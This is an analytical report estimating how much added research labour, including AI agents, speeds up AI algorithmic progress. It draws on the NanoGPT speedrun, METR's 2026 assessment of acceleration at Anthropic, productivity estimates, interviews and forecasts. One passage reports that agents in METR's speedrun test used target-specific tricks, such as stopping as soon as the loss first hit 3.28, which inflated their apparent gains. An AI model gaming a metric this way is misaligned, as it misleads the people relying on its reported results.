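The records with a constant cost cover a little more than one doubling of efficiency, so another 1.5-fold gain is a moderate extrapolation. Extrapolating to ten times the budget would go far beyond the data. At $2,500 per 1%, $1 million would cut training time to 1.5 seconds, which is hard to believe for a fixed model size and fixed chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this kind of optimization always has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Gundlach also expects the contest to reach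 a limit eventually, but thinks efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the model's design.

The example also assumes that the work happens in sequence. If a funder instead hired 40 people for two days each, many of them would try the same ideas. The contest can't show how much effort this would waste, because METR's calculation assumes a duplication parameter λ of 1, which means no loss.

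An extra $100,000 would add 40% to the labour that has gone into the contest so far. The example is therefore most useful for increases in labour of up to about 100%, in a field small enough for one more person to make a large difference.

### What AI agents achieve on the same task

To compare agents with people, METR let six AI models work on the speedrun without human help. They started from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 each over five days, including the cost of 32 H100 chips. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human labour would have made it 4% faster.

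On smaller budgets, some agents did better than people. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Two older models had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

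Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would need fewer experiments, but doubts that it would raise the agents' maximum gain by much. The newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, so ten times as much agent labour would produce far less than ten times the progress. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 50–60% of the two best agents' gains came from changes he would accept. Some of the other changes were tricks that worked only for this target, such as stopping as soon as the loss first reached 3.28.

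METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use agents. Four of the contest's official records credit an agent alongside a person. METR's April review found the ideas in these records fairly shallow, but no shallower than those in other recent records. One agent discovered that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, an error that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much compute these four records took.

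In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, an open-source project that automates this kind of search. According to NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, agents turn a goal into hypotheses, edit and test the code, keep the changes that improve the result, and report back to a person. In NVIDIA's demonstration, an agent built a visual counting task and trained a small model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. Nobody had worked on that task before, so large gains were easy to find. They are weak evidence of how much agents could improve algorithms that people have already worked on for years.

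Prime Intellect, a company, ran a harder test of 18 AI models on a version of the speedrun limited to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 runs without human help. Anthropic's Fable 5, which METR had not tested, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Two other Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, closed 53.6% and 39.4%. Newer agents are thus considerably better at this work than METR's results suggest. But an agent that stays behind the human record may only be rediscovering or remembering known methods. When METR started some trial runs from an early speedrun record, one agent openly applied improvements it knew from later records.

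### How much of the progress depends on scale

A method that saves time in a small model may save none in a model thousands of times larger, but some methods carry over. Chinese companies later used Muon, an optimizer invented for the third speedrun record, to train two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach finds that the contest's combined gains are almost as large in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, does not expect all of the gains to hold in larger models.

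Small experiments might also miss the most valuable methods. Gundlach and colleagues investigated this with ablation experiments, in which they removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Improvements that teams find separately can therefore overlap, so multiplying each team's gains overstates what extra effort achieves. The speedrun avoids this error because each record builds on all the previous ones.

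Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and extended the trends to the much larger models of 2023. At that scale they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, which is the product of three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 352-fold.
- A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold.
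- All other improvements they included contributed 2.6-fold.

The gains from the transformer and the new rule both grow with compute. Together they account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings in efficiency, or 88%.

A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. For models trained with a fixed 10^18 operations, Gundlach puts the gain at 155-fold, or 1.58-fold a year. This is close to the 1.61-fold a year he gets from the speedrun and earlier work on GPT-2, though he calls the close match suspicious. Including better training data would raise the speedrun figure to about 2.2-fold a year, but the evidence for this is very uncertain.

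The higher rate for large models is also uncertain, because it comes from extending trends to models that use tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments did. If the transformer's advantage grew 25% faster or slower with compute, the total gain would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to 352-fold at 2023 levels. Developers gained this increase by training larger models, without having to discover anything new, so added research effort doesn't deserve credit for it. This supports Chan and colleagues' expectation that historical estimates of r are too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

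*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, describes a similar experiment. Josephson's team tested several methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at every scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Published estimates of the savings from methods that help mainly at large scale, above all the transformer, reach 10- to 50-fold or more. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to these large-scale methods. The 99% is a rough judgement, because his team tested only one model size and relied partly on other people's work to decide which methods depend on scale.

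The share that depends on scale could also be higher than Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. They assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text, give a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain was 7-fold and 20-fold and grew with compute. Tests on small models can also make a method look too good. Forethought cites evidence that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce but can do harm when compute is plentiful. Nobody has measured how gains from post-training, which now absorbs much of the research effort, change with scale.

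### Whether added researchers need added compute

Compute can be necessary for discovering a method, or only for benefiting from it. The transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in very small models, so a researcher with a few chips could have discovered it, though she would have needed large training runs to get most of the benefit.

Even discovering the better rule for dividing compute required large models. The rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 was based partly on models that were too small, and it led developers to use too little training data. DeepMind researchers published a correction in 2022. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the corrected rule is only 1.2 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations, a difference that is easy to miss, but 3.7 times as efficient at the compute levels of 2023. If the most valuable future methods are like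 this one, adding researchers without adding compute would mostly produce the smaller improvements.

Forethought adds that such methods get easier to find as compute grows. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. This reduces the value of finding a method early, because the method achieves little until training runs get larger, and by then other researchers are more likely to notice it.

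Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 and the spread of Muon support him, as do Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments, which revealed the transformer's growing advantage in three days on eight older chips. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to test. Researchers looking for a successor to the transformer would have to train many candidates, each at several sizes, and tune every one carefully enough for a fair comparison.

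Josephson accepts that companies can find promising methods without constantly training their largest models. But he points out that experiments companies call small may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outside researchers can afford. Extrapolating from small experiments reduces the compute each added researcher needs, but doesn't eliminate it. A company that hires 10% more researchers to look for such methods would need roughly 10% more compute for medium-sized experiments, even if its largest training runs stayed the same size.

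## Observation of AI companies: what happened when AI systems added research labour

The spread of AI agents inside frontier companies is the closest event so far to a company doubling its research staff overnight, which none has done. Agents added labour faster than hiring could have, and they work where the largest models are built, so the results don't have to be extrapolated from a chess program or a 124-million-parameter model. If progress sped up as agents spread, the speed-up is evidence of what a large addition of labour achieves.

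### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

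Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Outsiders have to estimate nearly all of these quantities. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that most of the evidence behind the conclusions was removed.

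The main measure still available to the public is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI computes the ECI, and Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

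Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7x when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

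METR's overall judgement, based partly on the hidden evidence, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x, and its team members disagreed.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers, who mostly used AI as an assistant, credited it with speeding up their work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

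### Other explanations for the acceleration

The 80% guess is the least certain of these figures. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025. Even with training compute ruled out, experimental compute remains a possible cause, because it may have grown faster than before. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, for example, nearly quadrupled in a year.

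A new approach to training can also speed up progress without help from AI agents. Epoch AI finds that the industry's best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies developed reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. That acceleration was as large as the one at Anthropic, and it came before agents could do much research. A similar change in methods could explain part of Anthropic's recent gains, but outsiders can't check this because of the redactions.

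The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR says one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny, and other choices of method gave values between 1.1x and 2.9x. METR suggests that the figure is lower with all developers included either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

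The trend also rests on few models, so one or two unusually good ones can change the estimated pace considerably. Anthropic's own line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had eight data points and a slope of 13.6 points a year. The next frontier model, Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above the line, or five months of progress at that rate.

The AECI mostly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress may be faster on these than on tasks that are harder to define, which METR calls "messy", according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Developers can train directly on anything that is easy to grade, so this bias is likely to be larger in a period of heavy reinforcement learning. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the investigation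 ended and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Even with these problems, the public evidence makes it quite likely that Anthropic's progress accelerated, but it doesn't establish how much AI contributed. A 1.3x speed-up from AI would fit that evidence about as well as 1.7x.

### The implied elasticity

A total acceleration of 1.9x means that the extra pace is 0.9 times the old pace. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra, it adds 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. The elasticity of the pace to labour then follows from the increase in effective labour, which is the amount of unaided human work that people and AI systems together can replace:

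elasticity = ln(speed-up from AI) / ln(increase in effective labour)

If effective labour doubled, the elasticity is ln(1.72) / ln(2) = 0.78. If it quadrupled, the elasticity is only 0.39, because the same speed-up came from a much larger addition of labour. The table gives the elasticity for other values of the total acceleration, always with 80% of it due to AI.

| Total acceleration | Speed-up from AI | Elasticity if effective labour doubled | If it quadrupled | If it rose twelvefold |
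|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1.9x (main AECI estimate) | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 3x (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.60 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Under the main estimate, 10% more effective labour would speed up progress by 2% to 8%. Combining the company data with the λ from computer chess gave a little over 1%. But the addition of labour observed at Anthropic was large, at least a doubling, and elasticities may be different for small additions. If chips become scarcer relative to labour as agents spread, the first 10% of extra labour achieved more than the next 10% would today.

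The table measures the pace of all progress in capabilities, including the part that comes from larger training runs. Since growth in training compute did not speed up, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than 1.72x. Suppose AECI scores rise by a fixed number of points for each doubling of effective compute, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year in the baseline. Algorithmic progress would then have to become 2.7 times as fast for the sum of the two growth rates to rise by 72%. The elasticity of algorithmic progress would be 1.4, 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which of the same three assumptions about labour is used.

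Timing also makes the elasticities in the table too low. METR's 1.9x is the rate for a whole year, during which the agents kept improving, but most estimates of effective labour are for a single point late in that year. Depletion also lowers the measured pace.

The elasticities may overstate the effect of hiring more people. An assistant that makes each researcher faster creates no additional teams, so it avoids much of the duplication that λ describes. Hiring could add the same amount of labour but achieve less, because the new researchers would work in parallel with the existing ones and duplicate some of their work. The assistant's advantage over hiring will shrink if companies come to rely on thousands of agents that work separately.

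### How much labour AI added

The elasticity depends most on how much AI raises productivity, which nobody knows. According to The Indian Express, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates come from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence. People also tend to misjudge how much AI changes their productivity.

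Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the increase from what Anthropic's staff produced. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so research output didn't necessarily increase eightfold.

Kwa starts with the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is the product of code and other work, each raised to its share of the researcher's time before AI. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. An eightfold increase in code then raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The factor would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of their time, and 4.3 if it had taken 70%.

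The result depends very little on how easily code can replace other research work, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code is of little use, they stop coding once they have enough and do something else, so an eightfold increase in code means that AI made coding enormously faster and freed many hours. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest increase in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much code. The table shows some of Kwa's results. The first column is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, which differs from σ, the elasticity between researchers and chips.

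| Substitution between coding and other work | Increase in coding speed | Share of time spent coding | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The narrow range is partly a coincidence, because the effect of substitution in Kwa's formula almost cancels out when output rises by a factor close to e², or about 7.4. Substitution would matter more if code output had risen threefold or thirtyfold.

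The data rule out the case in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. In that case, a researcher who spent half her time on other work could at most double that work, so she would have no use for more than twice as much code, let alone eight times as much. Kwa also considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible, because they would require coding to have become more than 23 times as fast.

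These estimates assume that a line of code is as valuable as before. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and when Kwa allows for that, his estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code for the same work is now 1.83 times as long, the middle value from that experiment, then the true increase in code is 4.4-fold and researchers' output rises 1.8- to 2.1-fold.

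Researchers may also write code just because it has become easy or enjoyable. Kwa has seen colleagues build a visual map of a project's tasks, or redo a whole statistical analysis for one check. A reader of Kwa's note describes a related problem in product development, where a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of AI research, researchers could keep writing more code without improving algorithms much.

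AI may also speed up reading, planning and analysis. If it makes this work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's basic estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.2x. His central estimate is about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues disagree. An AI checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

Kwa's baseline is 2021–2024, whereas METR measured the acceleration from October 2025. Code per person at Anthropic had already reached 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Code per person therefore rose 3.2-fold over those two quarters. Under the Cobb–Douglas rule, a researcher's output rose 1.8-fold.

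An experiment gives a similar figure for one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when keen users choose the better tool. Kwa thinks Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6 internally by late 2025, so the comparison covers roughly the right period. However, the experiment was a pilot with a single, easily measured task, and by October Anthropic's staff had models more advanced than Fable 5.

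OpenAI's survey suggests an increase of the same order at another company. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep coding agents for three months. If 60% of the staff with agents can do as much as the full staff without them, agents multiply effective labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If labour's share of research is one third, the compute answer implies a multiplier of about 2, since 2.04^(1/3) × 0.7^(2/3) = 1. The two answers are fairly consistent, but the choices were hypothetical, and a team might adjust to losing either input over more than three months.

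These indirect estimates range from about 1.7 to 3, far below the twelvefold gain from the polls. They don't all use the same baseline, and the lower ones may not include the effect of the newest internal models. The main AECI estimate implies an elasticity of 0.59 if effective labour at Anthropic rose 2.5-fold over the relevant period, or 0.92 if it rose 1.8-fold.

### The conflict with growth theory

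Elasticities of 0.6 to 0.9 are higher than growth theory would predict. If labour's share is one third and there is no duplication, the elasticity of the pace to labour is 0.33, so a speed-up of 1.72x would need five times as much effective labour. With the λ of 0.39 from computer chess, it would need about 65 times as much. If algorithms in fact became 2.7 times as fast, that would need twenty times as much effective labour even without duplication.

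METR says it would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably have required a remarkable increase in other inputs. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

One way to resolve the conflict is to give labour more weight. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule that the pace of research scales with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output makes research 1.77 times as fast, close to the speed-up that METR's figures imply. Doubling the pace would require a 3.5-fold increase in output. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the exponents are a rough judgement and the labour estimate uses the earlier baseline.

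Agents may also free chips for experiments by making training code run faster or finding bugs before a large experiment fails, an effect that the formula does not count as labour. METR's data included improvements in how fully Anthropic uses its chips, but the public version gives no breakdown. Agents also use chips themselves, so the compute left for experiments could rise or fall overall.

Alternatively, AI's contribution may be smaller than 1.72x. If the speed-up were 1.24x, the low end of METR's range, and there were no duplication, effective labour would only have to double. This combination fits growth theory, Kwa's lower estimates and the OpenAI survey without further assumptions. It seems at least as plausible as an unusually high elasticity, especially since the industry's acceleration in 2024 shows that new training methods can raise the pace by themselves.

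The same reasoning also sets a lower limit on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. If σ is 0.5 and labour's share is one third, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can raise research effort to at most 1.5 times its starting level. An AI contribution of 1.72x would exceed that maximum, so σ would have to be at least 0.57. A contribution of 1.24x would allow a σ as low as 0.35. METR's finding is therefore evidence against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of about zero from frontier experiments, but it does not settle the disagreement between Epoch AI and Davidson, because their values are all above 0.57.

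METR looked directly for shortages and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is more informative than a regression on staff numbers, because METR could see internal forecasts and ask the people who allocate chips. But METR has little confidence in the conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned new details. An absence of shortages also doesn't show that extra labour is as productive as before, because progress can continue even if each additional researcher contributes less.

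### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI sped up its research rose through 2026. In April, the document accompanying Mythos Preview described the acceleration as well short of a sustained doubling due to AI, and said it was more in engineering than in research judgement, as Kwa reports. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By late September, its estimate was at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz.

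The apparent contradiction with METR's doubling arises mostly because these statements measure something else. Anthropic's standard in April was a doubling caused by AI, whereas METR's figure of about two includes all causes. Excluding the 20% that METR attributes to other factors leaves 1.7x to 1.8x, which is less than double. METR nevertheless considers Anthropic's judgement too favourable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

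OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about whether its models improve faster. For example, its agents' 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours measures the labour that agents can supply, but it doesn't measure how much sooner OpenAI found better algorithms.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to examine the length of real research tasks that the company's agents complete with 80% reliability. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because they need tasks with clear right answers. If he is right, effective labour grew less than benchmark scores suggest. The AECI would have the same bias, so the speed-up may also be smaller than it appears.

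In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts many of METR's conclusions but writes that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defends the redactions by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster, and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks. Separate figures for human labour, agent labour and experimental compute, even if given only as ratios to their October 2025 levels, would narrow the range of elasticities far more than another estimate of the total acceleration.

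## Researchers' judgements: interviews, surveys and thought experiments

AI researchers know things that company accounts and benchmark scores don't show, such as how long experiments wait for chips and how many turn out to be useless. Several groups have asked them how much faster AI would advance with more research labour. Most of the questions are about enormous increases in labour, with AI systems doing all the research, so the answers are only indirect evidence about the effect of a 10% increase or a doubling.

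### Interviews about 900 times as much labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replace each employee at their company. The copies have the employee's skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has enough extra chips to run the copies.

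The researchers estimated how long a given amount of progress would then take. The last column of the table gives ln(speed-up) / ln(increase in labour), the same formula used for Anthropic.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace, and time needed in the scenario | Speed-up | Implied elasticity to labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x | 0.06–0.16 |
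| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x | 0.18 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x | 0.13–0.34 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3x; 5–10x | 0.16–0.34 |

At these elasticities, 10% more labour would speed up progress by 0.6% to 4.3%. But the elasticities are averages over a 900-fold increase in labour, and the first 10% increase should speed up progress more than the last. For example, in the constant-elasticity function with equal weights and a σ of 0.83, 900 times the labour raises research effort about tenfold. The average elasticity is then 0.34, compared with 0.5 at the starting point.

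Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. A copy can write code in two minutes that would take a person an hour, but the training run that tests it takes as long as before. One researcher described a backlog of experiments already waiting for chips. Another could list many things to improve, from the model's design to the choice of training data, but would still need compute to test each change. More chips would clear a backlog, but they can shorten a single run only so far, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. So part of this limit would remain even if a funder paid for chips as well as researchers.

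The interviewees disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. One expected the experimental part of a project to go 5% faster if no experiment had a bug, while two others expected it to go two to five times as fast. Some interviewees counted it as a bug when a researcher misunderstood a question and noticed only afterwards that the experiment was pointless.

Small experiments would gain the most, because they are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher's example was training on human feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Another thought that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for particular uses, was limited more by talent than by compute. If so, extra researchers would be useful there even without extra chips. That judgement may be out of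 date, because companies have since moved to much heavier reinforcement learning. One interviewee doubted that more workers would mean proportionally more projects, since engineers create work for one another, such as code review.

Forethought found the five through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. A larger set of interviews suggests that this selection could matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen progress up close, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely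 to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors have high expectations.

Field and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate speed-ups. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of their interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI systems. If so, AI could add a lot of labour for running experiments while a few people still chose which experiments to run. A funder who hires people to choose better experiments might then achieve more than one who adds the same amount of coding labour.

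### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked for probabilities instead of speed-ups. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

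Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, so most of the acceleration would have to come from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms normally improve threefold a year, algorithmic progress would have to become 5.7 times as fast for effective compute to grow at three times its old rate. Someone who gives that a 20% chance could still expect more labour to speed up algorithmic progress considerably.

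METR then asked for the probability if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. The experts may have already expected such systems, or thought that other things would limit progress. The AI experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

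These medians may now be too low. The baseline period ends before the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, and METR's investigation found a further acceleration at Anthropic. But neither was measured in effective compute, and a threefold pace would have to last two years to meet the survey's definition. The survey is also very small, and its participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

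### The slower-company argument

A company with much less research labour than today's may be easier to imagine than one with hundreds of times as much, which nobody has seen. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
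| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time for each | one week | one year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | no better than today's median at frontier companies | similar to today's frontier companies | all world-class |

The automated company's staff are AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's output, so its extra labour makes it at least ten times as productive as the slow one. The step from the normal to the automated company is similar in size, so it should also bring at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is twentyfold.

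Greenblatt allows for duplicated work by treating 50 times as many workers as only about three times as much labour, but he counts the workers' gain in speed in full. Effective labour then rises about 160-fold, which implies an elasticity of 0.45 if AI progress becomes ten times faster and 0.59 if it becomes twenty times faster, or less if some of the speed-up comes from better staff. If the 30 copies in the Forethought scenario are discounted in the same way, the interviewees' answers imply elasticities of 0.09 to 0.68. Greenblatt's guesses imply elasticities in the upper half of that range.

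The argument fails if the returns to adding researchers flatten just above present staffing. This could happen if companies already have the right balance of researchers and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. Returns could also flatten if researchers already get nearly everything they can out of their chips.

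Greenblatt replies with another thought experiment, about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose AI researchers are all about as good as our median ones, and who have as much compute as we do. These aliens could also suspect that returns flatten just above their own level, but they would be wrong, because companies with human staff would do much better. He argues that unless we have specific evidence that human researchers are close to a limit, we have no better reason for the suspicion than the aliens do. He adds that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2025. If the balance between researchers and chips were delicate, one of the two should have become nearly useless during that growth.

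But AI researchers report that they have to wait for chips to run their experiments, whereas the aliens would have more chips than they could use. This suggests that extra labour would help present AI companies less than it would help the aliens. The point about compute growth is also weaker if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, because the number of such experiments has not grown nearly as much as compute.

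The guess about the slow company may be too pessimistic. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, so a company that suddenly lost most of its labour would waste much of its compute. A field whose researchers had always been slow would have developed other methods, such as automated searches through thousands of designs, and might lose less than a factor of ten. Greenblatt concedes the related problem that people need time to get started, which makes one week worth less than a fiftieth of a year.

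The argument makes it unlikely that progress would stop responding to labour just above the present level, but it doesn't establish a tenfold gain. The effects of small staffing changes are roughly symmetric unless returns change abruptly at exactly today's level. For example, a company that would become 2% slower by losing 5% of its researchers would become about 2% faster by adding 5%.

### Working with a tenth of the compute

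Greenblatt has also considered the opposite change, in which the researchers stay and most of the compute disappears. Drawing on guesses and some poll questions, he judged that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, once they had adapted. If the pace is proportional to compute raised to the power ε, this gives:

(1/10)^ε = 1/2.5, and therefore ε = log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 0.4

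In a Cobb–Douglas function whose exponents add up to 1, labour then has an elasticity of 0.6. The result is fairly sensitive to the judged size of the slowdown. A twofold slowdown would make the elasticity of compute 0.3, and a threefold slowdown would make it 0.48. Greenblatt's later rule, with 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, corresponds to a 2.8-fold slowdown.

The 0.6 applies when the same researchers work faster. When there are more researchers, Greenblatt raises the increase to the power 0.7 to allow for duplicated work, which lowers the elasticity to 0.42. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would then speed up progress by 34%, and adding 10% more researchers would speed it up by 4%. These effects are about three times those calculated from spending shares and computer chess.

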